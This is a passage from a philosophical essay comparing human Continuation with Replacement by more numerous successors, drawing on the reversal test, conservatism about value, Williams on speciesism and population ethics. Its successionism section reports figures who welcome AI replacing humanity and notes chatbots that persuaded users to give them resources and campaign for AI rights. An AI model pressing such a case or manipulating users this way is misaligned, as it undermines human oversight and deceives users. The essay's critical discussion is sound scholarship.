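A sceptic may suspect that all these arguments are excuses for a dislike of change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe evidence that this dislike is common. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable power, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8% chose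 the first group's.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for judgements that might come from this bias. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment to increase human intelligence. The test works as follows:

1. Someone thinks that raising a quantity, in this case intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would be good.
3. If they say no, they must think that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
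4. Since few of the possible levels can be like this, they need to explain why the present one is.
5. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

People who oppose making everyone four inches taller or shorter can pass the reversal test, because either change would mean altering buildings and clothes for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord consider similar reasons for keeping human intelligence at its current level, including the cost of the transition, the risks, and the possibility that evolution has already found the best level. They think all of these fail.

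We can apply the test to Continuation by varying the number of later lives. A woman who prefers Continuation rejects a change from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, and she probably wouldn't want a change to 10<sup>9</sup> either. She therefore seems to believe that a trillion happens to be the right number, unless she would gladly accept 10<sup>15</sup> human lives. In that case, she objects only to who would live those lives.

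The tester could then ask about how much later beings differ from people today. The test fails here because it needs a quantity that can go up or down, and the difference from people today cannot fall below zero. The test does work for a particular trait. If she objects that the successors are much more intelligent than human beings, she has to say whether she would prefer a less intelligent humanity. Even then the result would be less definite, because Bostrom and Ord say that the test has less force when the proposed change is very large.

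Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test to answer people who appeal to risk or the burden of transition. Suppose that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, so everyone takes a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than ever. Almost everyone would say that they shouldn't poison the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord infer that raising intelligence would have been good even if there had never been a chemical.

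Cohen's view seems to have the awkward implication that, just before the chemical disappears, people have some reason to poison the water, because they value a way of life that greater intelligence might disrupt. A conservative can answer that poisoning people is wrong for other reasons, and Bostrom and Ord allow that the difference between acting and allowing may matter morally, though they were asking only about consequences. Even so, if preserving our present level of intelligence this way seems ridiculous and not just wrong, the reason to preserve it is probably weak.

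We can similarly ask someone who prefers Continuation what she would do if natural evolution were slowly turning human beings into the successors. If she would let that happen, she may object to Replacement more because it is sudden, or because people choose it, than because humanity is lost. If she would try to stop it, she is at least consistent in her attachment to humanity as it is.

### Nebel's reply

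Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, accepts that people often prefer things because they are the status quo, but argues that this can be fully rational. If Cohen is right, a change in either direction may destroy an existing thing of value. Someone who opposes both changes can then give the explanation that the reversal test requires, without believing that the present level is the best possible.

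Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for the change may still be stronger. It also doesn't protect every status quo. He imagines a genie who offers to make the British drive on the right, with no accidents, no confusion and no new signs to pay for. Driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake, so conservatism gives Parliament no reason to refuse.

His example from the Book of Job is much closer to Replacement. God allows Satan to destroy Job's wealth and family, and later gives Job twice as many animals and ten new children. Job may reasonably be satisfied with the animals, but he still has reason to regret losing his first children, however well the new ones turn out. The comparison is imperfect, because Job's children died early and nobody does in peaceful Replacement. But if humanity is worth valuing for its own sake, successors can't make up for its loss,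 just as Job's new children didn't make up for the ones he lost.

Nebel accepts that on this view people's preferences can depend on what already exists. They have reason to prefer a valuable thing that exists to a possible replacement, but if the replacement had existed instead, they would have had reason to prefer that. By the same reasoning, an earlier human species would have had reason to resist being succeeded by ours, and our successors would have reason to resist whatever might come after them. A maximiser will find this arbitrary, because he wants a ranking that doesn't depend on who exists. But it isn't inconsistent, since nobody holds both preferences at once. Much ordinary attachment works the same way, as when parents are glad to have the children they have but would have been just as glad to have others.

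### How much better is enough

Cohen didn't say how much extra value would justify destroying something good. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him warning readers not to expect an answer. Cohen evidently thought some amount would, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his bias towards existing things as non-absolute. Pugh and colleagues explain that he thought people should regret what they had lost even when the gain is large enough.

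Pugh and colleagues suggest that the reason to keep something depends partly on its history. They imagine that Michelangelo could have broken up his *David* and used the material for an even better *Eve*, and they think Cohen would object. In a second case, Michelangelo finishes *Eve* without touching *David*, then immediately wants to break up *Eve* to make something better still. Destroying *Eve* seems much easier to accept, because nobody has had time to become attached to it. Humanity has a far longer history than any statue, so by this standard the reason to keep it should be unusually strong.

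On the total view, a preference for what exists could outweigh peaceful Replacement's lead in welfare only if it counted for about as much as 100,000 whole lives for every person now alive. The examples about statues and colleges don't support a preference that strong. They suggest that people may turn down a modest improvement, and perhaps a large one, but here the maximiser is offering nearly a thousand times as much.

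A conservative does better to deny that never existing is a loss than to say that no amount of extra value can justify destroying a valuable thing that exists. If no amount were enough, nobody could demolish a fine building to save a city. Denying that never existing is a loss still lets her save the city, because people would die if the building stood.

### Bad things, and things that do not yet exist

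Cohen's bias towards what exists can protect a sculpture without protecting slavery, because it covers only things that have value, and he held that justice always overrides it. Nebel's version likewise excludes the Nazi Party. Some events would be good for the party, but nobody has reason to want them, because the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

Bad features of good things are harder to deal with. Cohen considered whether people should use genetic engineering to get rid of envy, and said he wouldn't want to eliminate all of humanity's bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the particular creatures that people cherish. This may be right about vanity or absent-mindedness, but it is a poor defence of jealousy that leads a husband to harm someone. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man called Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his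 marriage and who takes a drug to reduce it. He is changing one part of himself to keep something he values much more. Similarly, someone who prefers Continuation can want human beings to become less cruel without wanting anything else to replace them.

None of these views directly favours things that don't exist yet. Cohen's principle applies to existing things. Scheffler thinks valuing a thing requires some acquaintance with it, which nobody can have with a future replacement. Nebel argues more generally from a view many philosophers hold, that coming into existence can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for that to be worse for. If the same goes for anything else worth caring about for its own sake, concern for the good of such things never gives anyone a reason to create more of them.

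This removes one reason for creating 10<sup>15</sup> successors, but it also removes that reason for creating a trillion more human beings. A conservative has to argue for those human lives indirectly, as a way to preserve something that already exists. A language needs new speakers to survive, and humanity needs new members, if humanity is something that can outlast its current members. If "humanity" is only a name for the people alive at a given time, every existing thing she values might survive peaceful Replacement, as long as the successors learned the languages and looked after the statues.

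## Taking humanity's side

Conservatism about value supports Continuation only if humanity is a valuable thing that can outlast its present members. Loyalty requires less, since people side with their families without believing that theirs is the best in the world. Williams thought that people could side with humanity in much the same way. Critics call this attitude speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. The dispute began over how people treat animals, but some technologists now also accuse people of speciesism for not wanting artificial minds to replace humanity.

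### Importance to us

Williams set out his view in a late essay, *The Human Prejudice*. He began with the Renaissance, when almost everyone who wrote about human nature assumed that human beings had some definite importance in the scheme of things. Those who celebrated humanity thought it very important. Martin Luther thought people were wretched sinners, but also that their wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about the tiny earth and the pitiless universe, seemed to Williams to share this assumption but to put humanity's importance close to zero.

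Williams thought that people who feel insignificant in the cosmos are as mistaken as those who feel important in it. If there is no cosmic point of view, human beings cannot be judged from it. What people do can matter only from some creature's point of view, and so far ours is the only one available.

This gave him a reply to critics who say that anyone who favours human beings must think them more important than other creatures in absolute terms. People who favour human beings need only think that human beings are more important *to us*, which is unsurprising since we are human. A woman who prefers Continuation can likewise say that humanity matters more to her, without claiming that its loss would make the universe worse.

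A maximiser can use the same argument. Ned Hettinger points out in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, that someone can deny that humans matter more without taking a cosmic point of view either. People who side with the animals also do so from a human standpoint. Williams's first step therefore favours neither the woman nor the maximiser, just as the denial of objective value favoured neither.

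### "It's a human being"

Critics also say that a preference for human beings needs a reason, and that "he's human" is no better a reason than "he's white".

Williams replied that racism and sexism have worked differently from favouring human beings. Few racists thought that merely mentioning someone's race was enough to justify discrimination. Either they discriminated without saying anything about it or, when challenged, they made false claims about intelligence and character that helped to keep the system going. People who favour human beings do so openly, for example when they campaign for human rights, and they don't seem to rely on further claims like these. If they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking what else is true of the people inside.

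Williams doubted that human beings' distinctive languages, literature and technology explain why people eat some animals but not one another. They could explain it only if it were simply better for culture and technology to flourish than for other species to do the amazing things they do. Williams thought this claim brought back the idea of cosmic importance. Even someone who accepted that idea, he thought, would have trouble showing why human beings should come first, since insects are as spectacular a product of evolution as any.

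He admitted that none of this proves that favouring human beings isn't a prejudice, since it could be one so deep that nobody can state a reason for it. He therefore looked at what the critics would put in its place. Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian who did most to popularise the term "speciesism", holds that killing a human being is usually more serious than killing an animal because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Singer calls a being with these capacities a person and would check for them in each individual, so an embryo isn't yet a person and someone with very advanced dementia may no longer be one.

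Williams asked why these capacities should be morally relevant if being human is not. If they are relevant because we value them, then being human is relevant too, since we also value human beings. The other possible answer is that the world is better for containing such capacities, but Williams thought this again relied on the idea of cosmic importance.

### An observer who feels everything

Utilitarians often explain impartial concern by imagining an observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and minds all of it equally. Williams argued that being this observer, and feeling every creature's pain as vividly as one's own, would be unendurable even for a few seconds. He thought anyone who acted on that experience would destroy the planet if they could. He concluded that people must care unequally to stay sane, and that this is not a defect they should try to correct.

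Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that the observer would take in happiness as well as suffering, and might well decide that the planet was worth keeping. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams. He doubts that the added pleasures would much comfort anyone who really felt all that pain, and compares the case to a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world of happy people if he had to torture one child to do it, and Alyosha says no.

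This seems to me the weakest part of Williams's case, or at least the easiest for a maximiser to get around.

A person can count 10<sup>15</sup> lives without feeling them, just as an epidemiologist can work out which vaccine would save more children without going through any child's illness. So a maximiser can give up the idea of an observer who feels every life and still rank outcomes the same way.

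Williams had another doubt about the observer that is harder to answer. Even if the observer could tell us which state of affairs was better, he asked, how would that bear on what each of us should try to do? His example was the suffering that wild animals inflict on one another. The observer would presumably want people to prevent it, but Williams thought there was "something altogether crazy" about the idea. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, by contrast, is inclined to think we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out, if we could bring that about with little sacrifice on our part.

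### The parallel with racism

Savulescu argued in 2010 that Williams's contrast between racism and favouring human beings was only an accident of history, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no false claims to support it. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's objection. Most of us would condemn a man who openly favoured white people and made no false claims to justify it, so the absence of such claims can't be what makes favouring human beings acceptable.

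Williams mentioned a second difference. Oppressed people can speak for themselves and demand a justification, and a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With animals, Williams thought, there is no other question to ask, because they can't argue back. Even if this justifies favouring human beings over animals, it doesn't carry over to Replacement, because the successors might well be able to argue back. Williams himself wrote that anyone who met intelligent aliens and wondered only how to treat them would have badly underestimated the problem.

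Savulescu also called species membership arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on which creatures can interbreed. He expected that we wouldn't much mind if we discovered that half of the people around us were made of silicon rather than carbon, and he took this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that "human being", as people ordinarily use the phrase, is much older than genetics, and that we would go on calling our silicon neighbours human.

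The philosopher Cora Diamond argued in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978) that this ordinary idea shapes much of moral life. We don't eat our dead, for example, even though a corpse can't feel or think. McMahan grants that such customs are hard to justify on a view like his, which is based only on each individual's own characteristics. He asks whether this challenges the view or the customs.

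Grau's reply keeps the idea of humanity from being arbitrary, but it also broadens the idea. If silicon neighbours can be human because they share our lives, successors who grew up among us and spoke our languages might also have some claim to be human. The more they had in common with us, the less Replacement would conflict with loyalty to humanity in this sense.

Kagan defended speciesists from the charge of prejudice, though he was not a speciesist himself. In "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016), he pointed out that people may believe on reflection that human interests count for more, just as Singer believes on reflection that all sentient creatures count. If relying on such intuitions is prejudice, Singer is prejudiced too. But Kagan doubted that many people are really speciesists. Superman comes from another planet, yet hardly anyone thinks that killing him would be less serious than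 killing a human being. Kagan concluded that most people care about whether someone is a person, or could have been one.

On Kagan's view, successors who could reason and plan their lives would have the same moral status as human beings. A woman who prefers Continuation can accept this. A mother puts her own children first without thinking that other people's children have a lower status. According to Grau, McMahan allows that people's special relation to other human beings may justify a small amount of partiality. Grau argues only that being human can matter morally, and doesn't try to say when or how much. Whether the woman's preference is justified depends mostly on how much it matters, because there would be a thousand successors for every later human being.

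### The benevolent aliens

Williams ended his essay by imagining that aliens come to Earth. If they were hostile, we would defend ourselves, and he thought this case ethically easy. In a harder case, the aliens are kind, reasonable and tolerably good-looking, and have far more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

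Williams expected human beings to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would organise under a banner such as "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists defend the identity of the Basques. They would appeal to loyalty to one's species, which he claimed is an ethical idea we already have. We use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

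The collaborators would appeal to principles that any rational being could accept. Williams noted that such principles might not settle how two very different species should live together, and the best arrangement could then be a non-aggression pact and a good distance between them. But if the two had to share a life, the principles might not protect human peculiarities, and on those assumptions the collaborators would be right.

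Williams then supposed that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, decide that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Collaborators might be reluctant to agree, but he didn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't just one more prejudice. At this point, he wrote, there seems to be only one question left: "Which side are you on?"

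Singer answered in 2009 that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find it necessary to remove humanity, but he said that if this were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our tribal instincts and accept it. Savulescu thought people could justify resisting on grounds of self-interest, which he treated as a source of reasons separate from morality. As Grau says, that changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether someone with impartial principles could resist on moral grounds. Self-interest also wouldn't justify resisting peaceful Replacement. Savulescu added that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. The successors in Replacement aren't superior, so a case for them has to rest on their numbers.

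Singer's answer assumes that we can find out what is right before asking whose side anyone is on. If there are agent-relative reasons, the right thing for a human being to do may be different from the right thing for an alien. Singer's objection to "my tribe, right or wrong" is stronger. Williams acknowledged the lies and "sheer violence" that often go with group loyalty. Loyalty to humanity can explain why someone resists without settling how much force she may use. An alien could also ask its fellows which side they were on. Williams's question can remind people of a commitment they already have, but it gives no argument to someone who lacks it or has a different one.

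### Successionism

Some people now hope for something like Replacement. Successionism is the view that humanity should accept or welcome replacement by more capable or more valuable beings, and its current supporters usually have artificial intelligence in mind. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 because Musk disagreed with him that people should let digital minds take over. Musk's view may have changed since. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace human beings, though he didn't say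 in the post what would happen to human beings afterwards.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AI systems to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

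The comparison with children is a reason to accept successors who are different from us and outside our control, but it gives us little reason to accept successors who kill us, because few parents would accept that from their children. It is also an odd comparison for an impartial maximiser to make. Parents care about their children because the children are theirs, so someone who welcomes AI systems as *our* children is appealing to a relation, just as Williams's resisters do.

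Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings on what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Vox describes a meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity carries it at present and asked, if AI could carry it much further, shouldn't we let it? One AI company researcher said over drinks that he could accept the end of humanity because AI systems learn from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

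The Vox writer replied that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This repeats the first step of Williams's argument. It answers the suggestion that the cosmos itself prefers the better successors, but not the suggestion that the successors' lives would be valuable to the successors themselves, as they would be in Replacement.

Other writers accept the idea of successors only under certain conditions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote in *Should The Future Be Human?* that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. None of these conditions depends on what the successors are made of. Someone might still see successors who met all of them as strangers and feel no loyalty to them.

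The word "successionism" is disputed. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that it hides a larger group, who reject replacement by AI but want machine-enhanced versions of themselves to replace biological human beings. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, separates successionism from "handoverism", on which human beings survive but a benevolent AI directs their future. Under handoverism the human line goes on, as it does in Continuation, so it might satisfy a person who wants only that, but it would not satisfy someone who also wants human beings to decide things for themselves.

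### Preferring one's own kind

Many opponents of successionism try to show that machines could never have valuable lives. Others grant that a definition of value that required flesh and blood would be hard to defend, and say that they simply prefer their own kind. They wouldn't let anyone sterilise their relatives to make room for kinder and cleverer strangers, and they feel the same about humanity. They can still accept a great deal of change, as long as each generation grows out of the last and welcomes the next. Since they object to being replaced rather than to changing, they might let it happen if evolution were slowly turning human beings into the successors.

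A preference for one's own kind gives people an agent-relative reason, as a preference for one's own family does. Different families may want different things, but all humans belong to the same species and can work together for its survival.

Critics reply that an inborn preference still needs endorsing. People also seem to have an inborn urge to hurt their rivals, and most try hard to control it. The two cases differ somewhat, because aggression gets in the way of most other things people want, while love for one's own kind only sometimes does. For example, a woman who prefers Continuation may also want there to be as much happiness as possible, and then her two wishes conflict.

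She has to decide which of them she stands by. Knowing that one is inborn won't settle that, but getting to know the successors might. People love adopted children who share none of their recent ancestry, and she could come to love successors too. If she did, she would have a reason to welcome them that didn't depend on how many there were.

### Why people believe it

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation of successionism's appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). People who build advanced AI generally know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they build it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. People also find it sad to imagine becoming obsolete and dreadful to imagine extinction, yet they have learned from centuries of experience that technical progress makes life better. Kulveit thinks these tensions create a demand for ideas that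 relieve them. Successionism relieves them by presenting the end of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable, and it can borrow from ideas already in circulation, such as collective guilt over the environment or the campaign to widen the circle of moral concern.

Kulveit says he is explaining why the idea spreads, whether or not it is true. One commenter objected that somebody could write a very similar essay about the AI safety movement, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads.

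The origin of a belief counts against it if the person would have formed it whether or not it was true and has no other grounds for it. An engineer who becomes a successionist shortly after joining an AI company has some reason to distrust his confidence. But the argument from total welfare doesn't depend on his motives. Sidgwick set out its main premises in the nineteenth century, long before anyone could have adopted them to ease guilt about working on AI.

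Explanations of this kind also apply to the other side. Evolution probably explains much of people's attachment to their own kind, and a successionist may say this discredits the attachment. But evolution probably also explains why people mind pain, and a maximiser won't want to conclude that pain doesn't matter. A woman who claims only to prefer Continuation is slightly safer than either of them. If Williams was right that wanting something doesn't commit a person to thinking it good, she has stated no belief that could be undermined by explaining its origin. She loses this protection if she also says that humanity's survival is good in itself.

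Kulveit also gives some direct arguments in an appendix. Human beings could become far wiser, individually and together, so any decision to hand over the world should wait until they have. Successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treat this as support for whatever form is likely to come soon. People shouldn't mistake an AI's skill at persuasion for moral insight, since some chatbots have already talked users into giving them resources and campaigning for AI rights.

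These are good reasons to be cautious about any real proposal, but they don't apply to Replacement as defined here, where the quality of the successors' lives is taken as given. Another of his arguments does apply. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery.

### What people say

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on extinction, with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. In a thought experiment adapted from Parfit, participants compared a world without a catastrophe, a world where a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one where it kills everyone. Nearly all ranked these from best to worst in that order, so the interesting question was which gap they thought was larger. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad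 will say that the gap between 80% and everyone is larger, although it involves fewer deaths.

In the main British sample, only about a quarter found extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone, and it was also higher when the victims were zebras. When the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise go on to a future better than the present in every way, the share was about three quarters. The researchers concluded that people asked about a deadly catastrophe think mostly about the deaths and suffering, and little about the future that would be lost.

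The sterilisation case is much like Scheffler's infertility case. The higher figure for it suggests that many people do care about humanity's survival when no deaths distract them from it, though about half still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. The experiment doesn't show how many of those who did would have minded it less if someone else had come after humanity.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 765 members of the public, who rated the protection of different groups' welfare on a five-point scale, scored here from −2 to 2.

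| Group | Average rating | Share giving the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.84 | 88% |
| Animals | 1.61 | 73% |
| The environment | 1.59 | 73% |
| Businesses and organisations | 0.24 | 17% |
| AI with subjective experience | 0.10 | 16% |
| AI without subjective experience | −0.58 | 7% |

People cared more about AI that could have experiences than about AI that couldn't, but they still rated it slightly below businesses. This is hard to explain as indifference to everything that isn't human, because people rated animals highly. Some people may doubt that an AI could really have experiences, even when asked to suppose it, and others may feel closer to animals than to machines.

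*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults, in which 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. The pollsters asked about who should be in charge, not who should exist, and they did not ask people to weigh their answers against an enormous number of happy lives.

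No survey can show that Continuation is the better future. Majorities have been badly wrong before, and Singer would say that preferring Continuation is another case of tribal instinct. Popularity matters more on Williams's view. If human beings are important because they are important to us, it is relevant whether most of us care about humanity's survival, which a survey can help to establish. Popularity also matters if preferences have standing, since whoever decides the future would then have to consider how many people hold each preference and how strongly. A poll of American adults is a small start, since it leaves out nearly all of the 10 billion people in the example and cannot include the successors.

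## Objections from the number of possible people

The successors will exist only if Replacement happens, so nobody can ask them beforehand what they want. Yet almost all of Replacement's advantage in total welfare comes from their lives. Whether that advantage matters depends on whether extra good lives make an outcome better. This is a central dispute in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people or different numbers of people.

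### Four theories applied to the two futures

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, and the average view by welfare per life. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's welfare before summing, so a life worth living can still make an outcome worse if its welfare is below that level. In the table, the critical level is half a unit. For the person-affecting view, the table shows the welfare of the 10 billion people alive today, the only people who exist whichever future comes about.

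| View | Continuation | Replacement, peaceful | Replacement, forced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.01 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.00001 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.000005 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Both versions of Replacement beat Continuation |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.999995 | Continuation ties with peaceful and narrowly beats forced |
| Critical-level | 5.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 5.00005 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | Both versions of Replacement beat Continuation |
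| Person-affecting | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | Continuation beats forced; peaceful is neither better nor worse |

On the average view, peaceful Replacement would rank first if the successors' lives were better than people's by any amount. Forced Replacement would rank above Continuation once those lives were better by five parts in a million, which is about three and a half hours in a life of eighty years.

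The average view also has odd implications. It implies that a world of ten extremely unhappy people would improve if an eleventh person joined them who was slightly less unhappy (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues 2022, *Population ethical intuitions*). Parfit objected that if the ancient Egyptians had lived better than anyone since, every happy child born now would lower the average across history, so people would have to study Egypt before deciding whether to have children.

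A woman who prefers Continuation could raise the critical level above 1, so that each of the 10<sup>15</sup> successors makes the outcome worse and Replacement ranks far below Continuation. But each of the trillion later human lives would also make the outcome worse, so the best future would be one in which people had no descendants.

### Why never existing may not be a loss

Person-affecting views suit her better. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea behind them in 1973, writing that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If Continuation comes about, no successor is worse off, so none has a complaint.

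In the argument about forced Replacement, she needed an enormous multiplier under Scheffler's rule only because the successors' missing lives counted as losses. If the successors lose nothing by never existing, Continuation is better for everyone alive today and worse for nobody, so she doesn't need a prerogative.

The peaceful version is harder, because on a person-affecting view the two futures can't be equally good. Suppose they were, and that one successor in Replacement could have twice as much welfare. This improved Replacement would be better than the original, because it would be better for that successor and worse for nobody. It would therefore have to be better than Continuation as well. But nobody who exists in Continuation is better off in the improved Replacement, so on a person-affecting view it can't be better. The way to avoid this contradiction is to hold that futures with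 different people in them can't be ranked against each other.

So she can't claim that peaceful Replacement is the worse future, but nor can the maximiser claim that it is better. A duty to bring about the best outcome then gives her no reason to give up Continuation. If she only wants permission to prefer Continuation, that may be enough.

### The non-identity problem

Her trouble starts when she thinks about her own descendants. Suppose people alive today could make themselves slightly richer by using up resources, which would cut the welfare of later people in Continuation to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. This policy would also change who was born, so after a few generations nobody with a life worth living could say it had made them worse off.

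Most people would still think the policy was wrong. This is the non-identity problem that Mogensen raised, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* ranks it among the most challenging in population ethics. Parfit sought a theory, which he called "Theory X", that would explain what is wrong in such cases without creating equally bad problems elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his conclusion that Theory X "will not take a person-affecting form".

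Someone who says that nobody will be there to complain if the successors never exist must say the same about the better-off people whom this policy prevents from existing. She can still object to the policy if she wants human institutions to last, as Scheffler and Frick suggest people should, because she then has a reason not to leave those institutions in ruins. But on this view the later people's poverty matters to her because of its effect on the institutions, when it ought to matter because they are poor.

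A weaker person-affecting view handles the problem better. On this view, being worse for particular people counts heavily against an outcome, but total welfare also counts. The view implies that the policy is wrong, but it also makes Replacement acceptable again. In the peaceful version, no particular person is worse off, so total welfare decides the matter if it counts at all. In the forced version, the losses of people alive today would again need about 200,000 times the ordinary weight.

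### Happy lives and miserable ones

Many people who see no moral reason to create a happy child think there is a strong reason not to create one who would live in agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry, and it is intuitive but hard to explain. If a happy person gains nothing by coming into existence, because she would not otherwise exist to miss it, then it seems a miserable person loses nothing either. One answer is that the miserable person, once she exists, has a complaint against whoever created her, whereas a happy person who never exists has none.

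The original case contains no miserable lives, but any real future would. If one later life in a thousand were miserable, Continuation would contain a billion miserable lives and Replacement a trillion. On the asymmetry, miserable lives count against a future, but happy lives don't count in its favour. Continuation then ranks above Replacement by a wide margin, but a future with no later lives ranks above both.

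Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, considers several interpretations of the idea that creating people is neutral within some range of well-being, and finds it hard to state one that doesn't give a society reasons to prefer an empty future when it chooses its policies. Caviola and colleagues note that Frick and Nebel both dispute the claim that the asymmetry should lead people to favour extinction. A conservative about value could say that humanity is worth keeping even though new happy lives add no value by themselves, but she would then have to decide how much misery she would accept to keep it.

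### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has a notorious problem of its own. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) gives Parfit's original statement of it. However well ten billion or more people live, a sufficiently huge population would be better still, if nothing else differs, even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living".

In the example, ten billion people are alive today. If each has one unit of welfare, then on the total view it would be better to have slightly more than 10<sup>13</sup> people with a thousandth of a unit each. The successors live as well as people do, so Replacement isn't itself a case of the Repugnant Conclusion. But on the total view, peaceful Replacement would be better even if the successors lived far worse, as long as each had more than a thousandth of the welfare of a human life, or about one good month spread over eighty years.

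This does not by itself refute the maximiser. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, say that it has proved surprisingly hard to find a theory that avoids the conclusion without implying something else very counterintuitive. They think the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters, not only utilitarianism. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that anyone who avoids the conclusion has to give up some other principle. If the woman avoids it, the maximiser can fairly ask which principle she gives up.

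She might reject the principle that each extra life adds as much value as the last. On the philosopher Thomas Hurka's variable value view, adding people to a small population matters a great deal, while in a large population it matters more to raise the average. Replacement would still be better on this view, but perhaps only slightly, since a trillion lives is already a lot. A modest prerogative might then let her choose Continuation. But if a thousand times as many good lives hardly improve the future, a maximiser could ask why preventing a thousand times as many deaths should matter much more. She would have to return to the person-affecting idea that losing a life is different from never having one.

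### Experiments on population size

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people are neutral about creating happy lives. Caviola and colleagues tested this and related ideas in nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated the effect of adding one more person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. Participants thought creating a happy life was about as good as creating a miserable one was bad, which is closer to the total view than to the asymmetry. A second experiment gave the same result, although participants cared less about an added life in a world of 10 billion than in an empty one.

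Participants didn't always prefer more happy people, though. In another experiment, they chose between two happy civilisations that would both last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. They preferred 10,000 people at a time to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to 10 billion. Their median answer for the ideal size was 1.5 million. The researchers had told them there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources, but some participants' comments suggest they worried about overcrowding anyway.

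In the experiment most relevant to Replacement, participants compared 1,000 people at the highest level of happiness, +100, with a larger population at a lower level. Some were told to answer quickly and others to think hard. A score above 4 meant a preference for the larger population.

| Larger population | Quick answer | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
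| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

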